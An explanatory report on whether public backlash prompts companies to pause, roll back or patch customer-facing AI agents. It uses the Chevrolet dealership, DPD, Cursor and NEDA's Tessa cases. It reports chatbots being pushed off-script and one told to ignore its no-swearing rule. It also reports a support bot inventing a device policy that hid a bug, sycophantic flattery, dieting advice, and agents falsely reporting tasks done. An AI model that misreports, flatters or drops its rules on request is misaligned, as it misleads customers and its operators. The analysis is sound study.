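# Public backlash as the trigger for pausing or fixing customer-facing AI agents

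## What it means to withdraw a customer-facing AI agent, and what can prompt it

Companies that use AI to answer customers have sometimes changed the system or switched it off within about a day of a customer posting a screenshot of its mistakes. The parcel firm DPD disabled part of its support chatbot in January 2024 after the chatbot swore at a customer, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. A Chevrolet dealership had removed its chatbot a month earlier, and in April 2025 a co-founder of the software company Cursor publicly disowned an answer from its email support bot, as Fortune reported. These episodes raise the question of whether companies can find such faults themselves or depend on customers to find them and bad publicity to make them act.

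A customer-facing agent is an AI system that answers customers or acts for them on a company's behalf, such as a chatbot on a shop's website or a program that replies to support emails. Definitions of "agent" vary, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, define one as an AI system that perceives its environment, reasons with some degree of autonomy and takes actions toward goals its user has specified. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, so a chatbot that only answers questions still counts, at the low end. The UK's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA, lists handling customer queries, processing refunds and recommending products among agents' uses in its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Under UK consumer law, a business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what an employee does, even if another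 firm supplied the agent, and a breach can cost it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Why a wrong answer can look like normal service

Many of these agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible language. When the model gets something wrong, the customer usually still receives a complete, grammatical reply at normal speed. The software that delivers the reply has worked correctly, so it records no error.

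Standard monitoring can therefore miss the fault. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company's engineers monitor large services, recommends four measurements: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to its capacity. A chatbot that invents a refund policy can produce normal readings on all four. The chapter counts a "success" response with the wrong content as a failed request, but says that only a test of the whole system, from request to result, can detect one.

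Such a test compares the answer the customer got with a correct one, which the company often lacks for open-ended conversation. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected practitioners' views for the US standards agency NIST. They separate operational monitoring, which checks that the infrastructure gives consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks that the system still works as intended. They list the lack of reliable reference answers as one obstacle to functionality monitoring, because such answers often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist.

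In experiments, AI agents were less likely to notice that a software tool had failed when it gave no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure slightly overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked. About 75% of the failures recorded by *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems made up of several agents, were classed as silent, meaning that the output looked plausible and the fault appeared only when someone read it.

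Some silent faults leave a trace that a program can check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents, including a retail one, that report a task as complete when the system's records show otherwise. If an agent falsely claims to have issued a refund, the company can catch the error by checking the payments database. It can't check for an invented policy in the same way unless someone has recorded the real policies in a form that a program can use.

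*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of silent faults in daily use, documenting 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system over eight weeks. In one incident, an error message got into the material that a language model was summarizing, and the model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at an AI company. The system had 4,286 automated tests, which kept passing during most of the incidents. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the faults. That figure can't be generalized to other agents, because Wu studied a single system that he ran himself and deliberately excluded every fault that the tests had stopped. The study does show that a system can have thousands of automated tests and still produce faults that any attentive reader would notice.

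### Rollback, pause and patch

A company that wants to stop a faulty agent from doing more damage has several options, and news reports tend to run them together.

A rollback returns a live system to an earlier version or state. Real Python's reference entry *rollback* calls it the fastest way to end an incident caused by a bad release, since the team restores the last working version first and looks for the bug later. The practice grew out of experience with outages. Google's engineers had seen so many follow new releases that they came to assume any release might contain a bug, according to Hilton's *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017). OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Restoring the previous version took around 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).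 ChatGPT is a product rather than a support channel like DPD's chatbot, but a rollback works the same way for both. It only helps if an earlier version lacks the fault, so a company whose agent has had the fault since launch has to choose another remedy.

A pause temporarily switches off the agent or its AI part. DPD, for example, disabled the AI element of its chat, but customers could still reach human staff by telephone and WhatsApp. Sometimes a company disables a whole feature because it has no narrower constraint to apply. Wang and colleagues describe how the design-software company Figma did this when a tool kept reproducing Apple's Weather app in response to generic requests.

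A patch changes the agent's instructions, filters or labels while the agent stays live. OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, on the night before its rollback began, to reduce the harm quickly. The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths patched its assistant, Olive, in 2026 after it talked to shoppers about its "mother". Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, suggests in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that the remarks came from scripts written years earlier, which the system probably displayed when a customer typed something resembling a birthdate. Woolworths removed the scripts. This would not have corrected the wrong prices that Olive had also quoted, which Gal attributes to a separate weakness.

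A company's choice of remedy roughly indicates how much it understood about the problem when it acted. To write a patch, someone has to locate the fault, or at least guess where it is. A company can order a pause without any diagnosis, minutes after reading a complaint. A pause also leaves the agent's future undecided. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and distinguished repair, which keeps a system in use, from abandonment, a decision to stop developing or using it. Many owners tried repair first and abandoned the system later. When a company announces a pause, outsiders usually cannot tell whether repair or abandonment will follow.

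### From fault to action

Each of these remedies is the last of four steps. A fault occurs, someone detects it, the company decides what to do, and then it acts.

The detection source is whoever or whatever first noticed the fault, whether a monitor, an employee, a customer or a journalist. An internal signal is any information the company collects itself, such as alerts, chat logs, staff reviews or support tickets. If a customer complains through the company's support form, the customer is the detection source and the resulting ticket is an internal signal. If the customer complains on social media instead, the company has to learn of the complaint from outside. Internal signals reveal a fault only when someone examines them, and a chat log may contain evidence of a fault for weeks before anyone opens it. This is one reason for the CMA's advice that someone with suitable experience should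 regularly review how an agent responds to queries, along with customers' complaints and feedback.

Companies do not always act on signs of a problem. Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, though nobody had identified the problem as flattery. The company went ahead because its other evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. Companies may also lack a procedure for responding to a problem they detect. A participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. Google's engineers also warn that staff who constantly receive alerts begin to skim or ignore them, including the real ones.

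Public backlash can lead a company to pause or fix an AI agent either by revealing a fault that nobody there had noticed or by pressing the company to act on a fault it already knew about. If the company did not know, better monitoring might have caught the fault before it caused a backlash. If it knew and waited, more monitoring would only have produced another ignored alert, because the problem was who had the authority or incentive to act.

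It can be hard to tell from outside whether public criticism alerts a company to a problem or pressures it to act on one it already knew about. Johnson and colleagues recount that Zoom users noticed its virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin. Some tweeted about it, but Zoom did not respond until one of the tweets went viral. The company may have missed the earlier tweets, or it may have seen them and found them easy to ignore. Either explanation would fit what Johnson and colleagues found across their cases, which is that highly visible criticism was more likely to get a timely response.

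### When backlash counts as the trigger

A trigger is the event or signal without which the company would not have acted when it did. Backlash was the trigger if the same company, with the same fault but no public posts, would not have changed the agent at that time. A viral post that makes a company change its agent today is the trigger for that change, even if the company would have found the fault in its chat logs a month later. But if an engineer had already begun to switch the agent off when the post appeared, the post was not the trigger, however many people read it.

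The order of events does not show whether public backlash prompted a withdrawal. In DPD's case, TechInformed reproduces the customer's post, dated 18 January 2024, and the OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, is dated 19 January. The BBC reported that word had spread on social media before DPD could make the change. DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before and that it had "immediately disabled" the AI element, but it did not say in that statement how it learned of the error. Its staff may have reacted to the post, or they may equally have noticed trouble after the update and needed some hours to deal with it while the post spread. The public record fits either explanation, because a bad update could have led to both the screenshots and an internal alarm.

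The reverse mistake is also possible when a company acts before any newspaper reports the fault. The company may seem to have found it on its own, when an employee had seen a post about it that had only a few dozen readers.

Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners explained publicly why they had abandoned an algorithm, and they suspect that shareholder pressure or financial projections played a part that public sources do not mention. Fear of legal liability could also go unreported. Woolworths was unusually direct when it said that it had removed Olive's scripts "as a result of customer feedback", though that could include private complaints as well as public posts. OpenAI wrote that it had spent two days watching early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback" before it acted, which does not distinguish its own measurements from what users had told it. Dated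 internal records would be much stronger evidence than these statements. Without them, an outsider can at best say that one explanation is more likely than another.

Five questions make it possible to compare one episode with the next:

1. Who noticed the fault first?
2. By what signal did the company learn of it: an alert, a support ticket, a staff review, a public post?
3. How long did that take? The time to detection runs from the start of the fault to the company's learning of it, which may be well after the first customer noticed.
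4. What did the company change, and was the change a rollback, a pause or a patch?
5. How does the company's account compare with the public timeline?

Wu argues that every agent incident report should record who noticed the fault and how long it had been silent. In his system, finding a silent fault took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and they offset some of each other's weaknesses. Case reports establish dates and the wording of public statements, but rarely what staff knew. Cases in which criticism brought no withdrawal help to show whether publicity makes a difference. Post-mortems, in which companies explain what went wrong and why they did not catch it sooner, describe the internal process, but the companies writing them have reputations to protect. Counts of recorded incidents cover far more systems but seldom include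 faults that companies fix quietly. Tests of monitoring can estimate whether a check would have caught a given fault, but not whether anyone would have acted on the alert. Research on how firms respond to complaints in general, most of it unconnected with AI, addresses that last question by examining when public pressure gets a company to act on information it already has.

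## Case reports: the Chevrolet dealership, DPD and Cursor

Public knowledge of these three episodes depends largely on who was willing to talk. The head of the firm that supplied the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot gave an interview and let a reporter read some of its logs. A co-founder of Cursor answered customers on two public forums. DPD issued a statement of a few sentences, and several outlets printed the same words.

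The episodes also differ in whether the user provoked the bad output. A fault is provoked if the user was trying to get bad output, and unprovoked if a customer asked an ordinary question. Users were trying to get embarrassing answers from the Chevrolet chatbot, whereas Cursor's customer only wanted help with a login problem. DPD's chatbot had both kinds of fault in a single conversation.

### The Chevrolet dealership, December 2023

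Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, had a website chatbot that ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Fullpath, which sells marketing and sales software to car dealers, supplied the chatbot and had been offering ChatGPT-based chatbots for about six months. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers were using them, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). Fullpath advertised that installation took "zero effort", because a dealer only had to add a snippet of code to its website, according to Gizmodo's *I'd Buy That for a Dollar*.

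On Saturday 16 December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at Chevrolet Bolts on the dealership's site when he noticed that the chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". To see how general it was, he asked it for a Python program, and it wrote one. The notes to White's podcast, Embedded.fm's *467*, confirm that he asked for code for fluid dynamics problems and that someone else later asked for the $1 car. White posted screenshots on Mastodon, where they drew thousands of likes and reposts. Hours later another person copied them to X, where they went viral. They also spread through Threads, according to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*.

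Other people then tried the chatbot. Chris Bakke, a Silicon Valley technology executive, got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar and to add, "That's a legally binding offer—no takesie backsies." Bakke had told the chatbot to use that wording, and Business Insider pointed out that the offer was not binding. Another user posted a long chat in which the chatbot appeared to recommend a Ford pickup. By 19 December, Boing Boing's *It's easy to trick Chevrolet's stupid AI chatbot* (2023) had linked to further exchanges, including ones in which the chatbot agreed to sell a Tesla and wrote fan fiction about a racing driver.

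On Sunday 17 December, Horwitz received an automated alert on Slack, a workplace messaging service, about unusually heavy traffic on a client's website. Moments later, an employee posted a tweet in Slack about someone pranking a dealership's chatbot, which both Horwitz and the employee recognized as Fullpath's. Horwitz and his team "quickly" shut it down on that dealer's site, though Business Insider does not report the time.

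An internal metric did trigger an alert, by this account before anyone at the company had mentioned the tweet. The metric was site traffic, one of the four standard measurements that Google recommends, and it gave Horwitz no information about what the chatbot was writing. A successful advertisement could have set off the same alert. The extra visitors had very likely come because of the posts, in which case the alert was an effect of the publicity and Fullpath had not discovered the fault independently.

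So the posts probably triggered the shutdown, since without them there would have been no surge in traffic and no tweet for the employee to share. Fullpath might have investigated the surge and found the pranks in its logs even if nobody there had seen the tweet, but the public posts would still have been the cause. No one has reported that White's exchange on the Saturday, before the crowd arrived, set off an alarm. A content monitor, which checks what an agent says, might have flagged a car dealer's chatbot for writing Python.

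#### Who switched the chatbot off

Published accounts disagree about who removed the dealership's chatbot. The Autopian wrote that the dealer had dropped it, but was still waiting for the companies to comment and seems to have inferred this from the chatbot's absence. Boing Boing believed that each dealership had to turn off its own copy. Business Insider, whose reporter had spoken to Horwitz, wrote that Fullpath's team removed it. This account is the best supported, although it comes from Horwitz, who as chief executive had an interest in appearing quick to act.

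A salesperson's remarks to the same reporter are consistent with this. The salesperson knew of some strange activity on the website but little more, and said the marketing team was in meetings all Monday. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, contacted The Autopian to stress that individual dealers sign up for such tools themselves. The dealership's name was on the website, but it seems to have depended on its supplier, Fullpath, to notice the fault and deal with it, since Fullpath held the logs and had the traffic alert.

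Fullpath paused the chatbot only at Watsonville, and patched it at other dealers while leaving it live. About a day after the first posts, The Autopian tested chatbots that appeared to be Fullpath's on other dealers' sites and found that they refused any question unrelated to cars. Fullpath also released an update that it said would identify pranksters and ban them automatically.

The patch worked only in part. Gizmodo's reporter tried the chatbot of Quirk Chevrolet, a dealer in Massachusetts, and after a little prodding got it to discuss Harry Potter, espionage and the film *Three Days of the Condor*. It also wrote a poem about Chevrolet. The system soon blocked him, with a message that his chat access had been "temporarily paused for further investigation". The ban seems to have worked as Fullpath described, but only after the chatbot had given the reporter several answers he could have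 posted.

#### Fullpath's figures

Fullpath gave two conflicting accounts of the weekend's numbers. In a statement printed in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, the company counted more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat and said that the chatbot had "thwarted every attempt". A few days later, in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) counted hundreds of attempts to hack the chat, all unsuccessful, and 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things, of which 99% failed.

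The later version is more believable, because the screenshots show that some attempts to get silly answers worked. If 99% of the 3,000 attempts failed, about 30 succeeded, or between 15 and 45 if Fullpath rounded to the nearest whole percent. That total is plausible, since news reports and social media posts describe around ten different off-topic exchanges. Business Insider confirmed that the chatbot often rejected silly requests and insisted on talking about cars, but it read only some of the logs, which isn't enough to confirm the 99% figure. Some of the attempts may also have come after Fullpath tightened the chatbot's limits, in which case the original chatbot was easier to mislead than the figure suggests.

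Even if the 99% figure is accurate, it gives little protection against persistent users, because a single screenshot can embarrass a company. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, or 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real users learn from their failures and copy wording that worked for someone else, so their odds are probably better. Horwitz said that, according to the logs, people were "at it for hours".

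#### Would a real shopper do this?

Horwitz's main defense was that the pranks had nothing to do with normal use. In his own post he wrote, "Real shoppers don't do this stuff." He told Business Insider that most people ask the chatbot about a brake light or a service appointment, and that anyone who wants to make a chatbot do silly tricks can do so.

This argument has some merit. Bakke did not believe he had bought a Tahoe, no report describes a customer who relied on a false price, and Fullpath said the chatbot had never disclosed confidential dealership data. The pranks embarrassed the dealership and left it without a working chatbot, but they don't show that the chatbot had misled anyone who was trying to buy a car.

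But White, who started it, was thinking about getting a new car and was on the site to look at one. He asked a deliberately off-topic question and got an answer without hours of trickery. A commenter on The Autopian's follow-up article, who had managed call centers for ten years, called such pranks on customer service "absolutely normal". One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but a company that puts an open-ended chatbot on a public website should probably expect some visitors to play with it.

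The defense also omits how often ordinary shoppers got wrong answers, which is a more important question. Fullpath cited hundreds of sales and service leads a month, a high conversion rate and satisfied shoppers as evidence that the chatbot was good for business. None of those figures would reveal a wrong answer that the customer believed. Someone who got bad advice about a brake light might still book a service appointment, and Fullpath would count the conversation as a success.

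### DPD, January 2024

Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, used DPD's online chat to try to find a missing parcel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that the chatbot could not track the parcel and failed to connect him with a human. Beauchamp then amused himself by asking for a joke and, after that, a poem. The chatbot wrote about a useless DPD chatbot that could not track parcels or give delivery dates. The poem ended with DPD shutting the chatbot down and everyone rejoicing.

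The customer prompted the chatbot's other replies deliberately. The chatbot had told him it wasn't allowed to swear, but swore when he told it to ignore the rule. When he asked it to recommend better delivery firms and to "exaggerate and be over the top in your hatred", it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. He wrote that the exchange gave him "an entertaining 10 minutes".

Beauchamp posted the screenshots on X on Thursday 18 January 2024. The BBC reported that one post drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, and TechInformed counted more than 25,000 likes. DPD's statement blamed an update "yesterday" and said that the AI element had run "successfully for a number of years" and that the company was now updating it. The BBC, TechInformed and Quiroz-Gutierrez all carried the statement, but none had independent evidence that an update was to blame, so their reports don't corroborate DPD's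 explanation.

DPD's statement said the update had happened "yesterday", which narrows down the dates. If the update caused the swearing, it must have come before Beauchamp's post of 18 January. The statement responded to that post, so DPD cannot have issued it before the 18th. The update therefore took place on 17 or 18 January, and the statement followed the next day. On DPD's account, the fault lasted two days at most before the company switched off the AI element. That would be a short time to detection, but the estimate depends entirely on the company's explanation of the cause.

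DPD's claim to have "immediately disabled" the AI element is harder to interpret, because the company did not say whether it meant immediately after the error occurred or immediately after its staff learned of it. The BBC's report that the story had already spread contradicts the first reading but not the second, and staff may have learned of the error from Beauchamp's post.

Beauchamp is the first person publicly known to have seen the fault, but a DPD employee, or another customer who never posted about it, could have seen it earlier. Because an internal alarm after the update could have alerted DPD, the case for backlash as the trigger is weaker here than at the Chevrolet dealership.

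DPD announced a pause and repairs rather than a rollback, which is a little surprising. If an update had introduced the fault, the company presumably had an earlier version without it, and could have returned to a system that, by its own account, had worked for years. A rollback may have been technically difficult, switching off the AI may have been the fastest option, or staff may not yet have established that the update was the cause. The reason is unclear from DPD's statement.

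#### Whether the AI came back

DPD described the AI element as "currently being updated", which suggests that it intended to restore it. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on Monday 22 January that the chatbot "seemed to be back online". If that included the AI element, the interruption lasted about four days at most. But DPD had disabled only part of its chat, so a visitor that Monday might have been using the scripted part alone. The sources don't establish when customers could next talk to the AI, or what DPD had changed in it.

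#### The complaint underneath

DPD's chatbot had already failed to find Beauchamp's parcel or pass him to a person before he provoked it into swearing and insults. He began his post with those failures, calling the chatbot "utterly useless at answering any queries", and added only at the end that it had also sworn at him. DPD's statement addressed an "error" after an update but did not mention tracking or the transfer to human staff.

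The parcel did not turn up either. Beauchamp told the broadcaster ITV, in remarks that TechInformed reprinted, that he had heard nothing and knew only that someone had sent it back. The publicity coincided with a quick end to the output that embarrassed DPD, but there is no sign in these reports that it improved the service Beauchamp had been trying to use. Other customers were more likely to encounter the chatbot's failure to find parcels than its swearing.

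### Cursor, April 2025

Cursor is a program that helps software developers write code. Goldman (2025) wrote in *A customer support AI went rogue*, published in Fortune, that its maker, Anysphere, had reached $100 million in annual revenue and was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of almost $10 billion. Anysphere used an AI bot that signed itself "Sam" to answer support emails.

Much of the later coverage derives from a single article in the technology magazine Ars Technica. CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) reposted it, and Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025) retold it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Together with Fortune's report, the company's posts and its users' forum threads, they give this order of events:

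- **Monday 14 April 2025.** A developer with the username BrokenToasterOven noticed that logging in to Cursor on one computer ended the session on any other. The developer emailed support. "Sam" quickly replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".
- **After the email.** The developer described the problem on Reddit. Other users took the post as confirmation of a new policy, and complaints spread there and on the forum Hacker News. Moderators of the Cursor section on Reddit later deleted the original post.
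- **Three hours later,** by Fanatical Futurist's account, Cursor replied on Reddit. The reply came from Michael Truell, a co-founder, who wrote, "We have no such policy."
- **Later that week.** Truell apologized again on Hacker News and said that the company was now labeling AI replies to support emails. He also said that the developer who raised the issue had received a refund.
- **17 and 19 April.** The Ars Technica article appeared, followed by Fortune's.

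Goldman wrote that Truell "finally" posted on Reddit and that the response seemed to come too late. Three hours is not long for a company to respond to a forum post, but in that time users announced that they were leaving. Cursor had replied before the press coverage of 17 and 19 April, so if public pressure prompted the reply, it came from customers on the forums and not from journalists.

#### A real bug and a false explanation

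Cursor was logging people out by mistake, and its support bot then told a customer that this was deliberate. Truell wrote on Reddit that the company had released a change to improve session security and was checking whether it had caused the logouts. The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, later reported that the company had fixed the problem. It appeared to be a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of events. It created unwanted extra sessions on slow connections.

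Users had worked out much of this themselves. In *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer reported that a single login had created more than ten sessions and forced another device out. Someone replied that the problem occurred in version 0.48.9 and that rolling back to 0.48.7 had solved it.

The bot's answer hid the bug. An engineer who saw several emails about unexplained logouts would have reason to look for a fault, but here the bot answered first. Truell explained that the company used AI-assisted responses as "the first filter for email support", and the bot answered a bug report as if it were a question about an existing policy. It probably did so more than once, since it told "several customers" about the supposed change, according to a New York Times extract in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*.

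The developer who wrote to support did not know that the answer was false or that Sam was a bot. The people complaining on Reddit were angry about a policy they believed was real. Customers therefore detected the logouts but not the bot's error. The company identified the false answer after public complaints brought it to light, and in the public accounts, Truell was the person who recognized the error.

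#### Was the policy invented?

News reports described the policy as entirely made up, and Truell's reply supports them, but threads on Cursor's own forum complicate this account. In *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a user complained of constant logouts that had begun about a week earlier, and one reply said that people shouldn't use Cursor on several devices at once. Another reply came from someone who seems to have been speaking for the company, since they referred to "changes we made". This person said that customers could indeed use Cursor on only one machine at a time, but that the company wanted to support people who moved between machines. They described the logouts as an unintended side effect that the company expected to resolve within 24 hours.

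Other forum answers were similar. A reply in *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account* told a customer that two or three devices were fine, but that simultaneous use "isn't currently working" and might lead to account restrictions. A reply in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously* warned that "our system" might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log the customer out of one device.

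The bot's statement was still wrong, because it said one device per subscription, and the forum replies allowed several devices as long as the customer used them one at a time. Truell then told customers they could use Cursor on multiple machines, without mentioning the one-at-a-time limit. Cursor has not published what information the bot had, so the bot may have exaggerated a real restriction or produced a plausible explanation with no basis. If the company's representatives described the rule differently, though, an employee who reviewed Sam's email might not have spotted the mistake at once.

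Customers were also complaining about the logouts on the forum, which Cursor ran and read. It is unclear whether the first complaints came before the Reddit post. If they did, the company knew, or could have known, about the bug before the public uproar, but not necessarily about the bot's emails, which only the recipients and anyone with access to the support inbox could see. Sam told customers who emailed about the logouts that nothing was wrong, while those who asked on the forum might have got a human answer and a promise of a fix.

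#### What Cursor changed

Cursor kept the bot running. The patch it announced was a label telling customers when an email came from an AI, which answered one of the main criticisms. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human", in a comment Goldman quoted in Fortune.

An AI label warns customers to be more careful but doesn't make an answer more accurate, so they still have to find out whether a clearly stated policy is true. Truell called his remarks "very early results" of an investigation, and the company may have corrected the bot's instructions or sources later without announcing it. Fixing the session bug removed customers' reason for asking that particular question, which would have stopped most of the false answers even if the bot hadn't changed.

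Cursor's support drew other complaints at the time. Melanie Warrick, a customer and the co-founder of a healthcare AI company, told Goldman that she had run into a persistent error the week before and that support had sent the same canned, "likely AI-generated" reply several times without solving it. She stopped using the feature. Her complaint was less dramatic than the invented policy, and it became public only because a journalist was already writing about Cursor.

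Cursor remained enthusiastic about automated support. In December 2025 Truell said that the company had automated roughly 80% of its employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). That figure covers only internal requests, so it doesn't measure how well Cursor's customer support was working. Customers were still complaining about that support in 2026, in a forum thread called *Cursor customer support is really bad?*. A reply there told them to email about billing problems because the forum team had no access to the billing systems. Someone who complains in the wrong place may therefore reach staff who can't investigate the complaint.

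#### How many customers left

Accounts of the damage are more definite the further they are from the people involved. Users on Reddit and Hacker News said they were canceling or threatened to. Goldman writes of "reports of users cancelling their subscriptions" in one part of the article and "a wave of cancellations" in another. The AI Incident Database says the incident "reportedly" led to cancellations. Cursor has published no cancellation figures and did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

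Some of the anger was about the logout bug rather than the bot. In the forum thread *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, customers wrote that they were considering other products because they had to log in again whenever they changed computers. Even a reliable count of cancellations that week would not separate people who disliked the supposed policy from people who were tired of the bug.

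### Why the kind of fault matters

People who provoke a chatbot into misbehaving recognize the bad output because they were trying to get it. They check every reply for signs of success and often have a screenshot ready to post. Posts about White's Python program, Bakke's $1 Tahoe and Beauchamp's swearing chatbot appeared soon after the conversations, and anyone who saw them immediately understood what was wrong.

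When a chatbot makes an error unprovoked, the customer usually wants the answer and has little reason to doubt it. Cursor's false policy became public because it annoyed people who depended on using several computers, and because many of them were experiencing the same logouts. If Sam had invented something more welcome, or something that affected only one customer, there might have been no post. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, described a refund policy that didn't exist, which a customer would have been pleased to hear about. Public posts are therefore likely to reveal absurd answers much more reliably than believable ones, even though believable ones mislead customers more.

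The companies' remedies did not match the seriousness of the faults. Fullpath and DPD switched off chatbots that had mostly embarrassed them, while Cursor kept running a bot that had misinformed paying customers about what they had bought. One likely reason is that anybody could visit the Watsonville or DPD chat and try for another screenshot, so staying online risked more ridicule, whereas Cursor's bot, Sam, answered emails in private. Cursor could also correct the false statement with a single post, but no announcement by Fullpath would have stopped people from asking its chatbot for cheap cars. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a pause can depend as much on how easily outsiders can repeat a fault as on the harm it does.

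The table below lists, for each episode, the answers to the five questions, the kind of fault, and the case for backlash as the trigger.

| | Chevrolet dealership | DPD | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | 16–17 December 2023 | 17 or 18 January 2024 (update, by DPD's account) to 22 January (chat apparently back) | 14 April 2025 and the following days |
| **Kind of fault** | Provoked | Swearing and insults provoked; failure to track the parcel or reach a human unprovoked | Unprovoked |
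| **Who noticed first** | Chris White, a shopper testing the chatbot | Unknown; Ashley Beauchamp is the first person known to have seen it | Customers noticed the logouts; the company recognized that the policy was false |
| **How the company learned of it** | Traffic alert, then a tweet shared by an employee moments later | Not disclosed | Probably the public complaints; the earlier support email had gone to the bot |
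| **Time to detection** | About a day after White's exchange; the weakness itself may have existed since installation | Two days at most, if the update was the cause | About three hours after the public complaint; unknown for the bot's first false answer |
| **What changed** | Pause at Watsonville; patch at other dealers | Pause of the AI element; unclear when it returned | Patch: labels on AI replies, with a separate fix for the session bug |
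| **Company's account against the public timeline** | Consistent on the shutdown; two conflicting counts of the attempts | "Immediately disabled", but the story had already spread | Denied any such policy; forum replies had described a looser limit on simultaneous use |
| **Was backlash the trigger?** | Very likely; the traffic alert was probably an effect of the posts | Plausible but unproven | Likely for the correction and the labels; less certain for the bug fix |

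## Comparison cases: when public criticism did and did not lead to withdrawal

The Chevrolet, DPD and Cursor cases cannot show that going viral makes a company withdraw an agent, because they were picked for having gone viral. In each case a change followed publicity, but there are no cases without publicity to compare them with. A proper test would count how many faulty agents their owners changed and how many they left alone, both among agents that drew public criticism and among agents that did not.

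Suppose that in one year 100 agents made mistakes that spread online, and companies changed 20 of those agents. Another 1,000 agents had faults that never became public, and companies changed 200 of them. The rate is 20% in both groups, so publicity made no difference. But the press would carry 20 stories about companies acting after a backlash and almost none about the 200 quiet repairs, and readers would probably conclude that companies act only under pressure. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises here because only the public cases enter the record. Even complete counts wouldn't establish whether publicity caused a change, because a more serious fault both attracts more attention and gives the company a better reason to act.

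*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) states that public failures of McDonald's drive-through system, DPD's chatbot and New York City's MyCity chatbot "led to project cancellations", but the timelines support this for at most one of the three. DPD said it was updating its AI, and MyCity was still online when the paper appeared. McDonald's did end its test, but 16 months after the press had reported the errors, and for reasons that remain in dispute.

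Agents that stayed online despite criticism are harder to find than withdrawn ones, because companies don't announce that a chatbot is still running. *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI* (Sohail, 2026) reports a Reddit user's complaint about poor AI replies in the US phone company's live chat. The article mentions no response from Verizon and no change to the chat, so the outcome is undocumented. Seven other cases are better documented.

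### Withdrawn or changed after complaints

#### NEDA's Tessa, 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline on 30 May 2023, less than 24 hours after a user sent the charity screenshots. The user, Sharon Maxwell, is an eating disorder consultant who had an eating disorder herself for years. When she asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

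NEDA's vice-president for communications, Sarah Chase, first called Maxwell's public post "a flat out lie", then apologized and deleted her comments after Maxwell shared the screenshots, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*. In an Instagram statement reproduced by Fortune (2023), NEDA said the problem had come to its attention on the night of Monday, 29 May. Publicity alone brought a denial, so the proof in the screenshots seems to have mattered too.

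Chase had earlier told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script". She may have been sincerely describing an earlier version. The researchers who built Tessa had given it only prewritten responses, and in a study of 2,409 users they had reviewed more than 52,000 comments to look for inappropriate replies. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new responses. The dieting advice came from this new version, which the researchers' review had not covered. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity.

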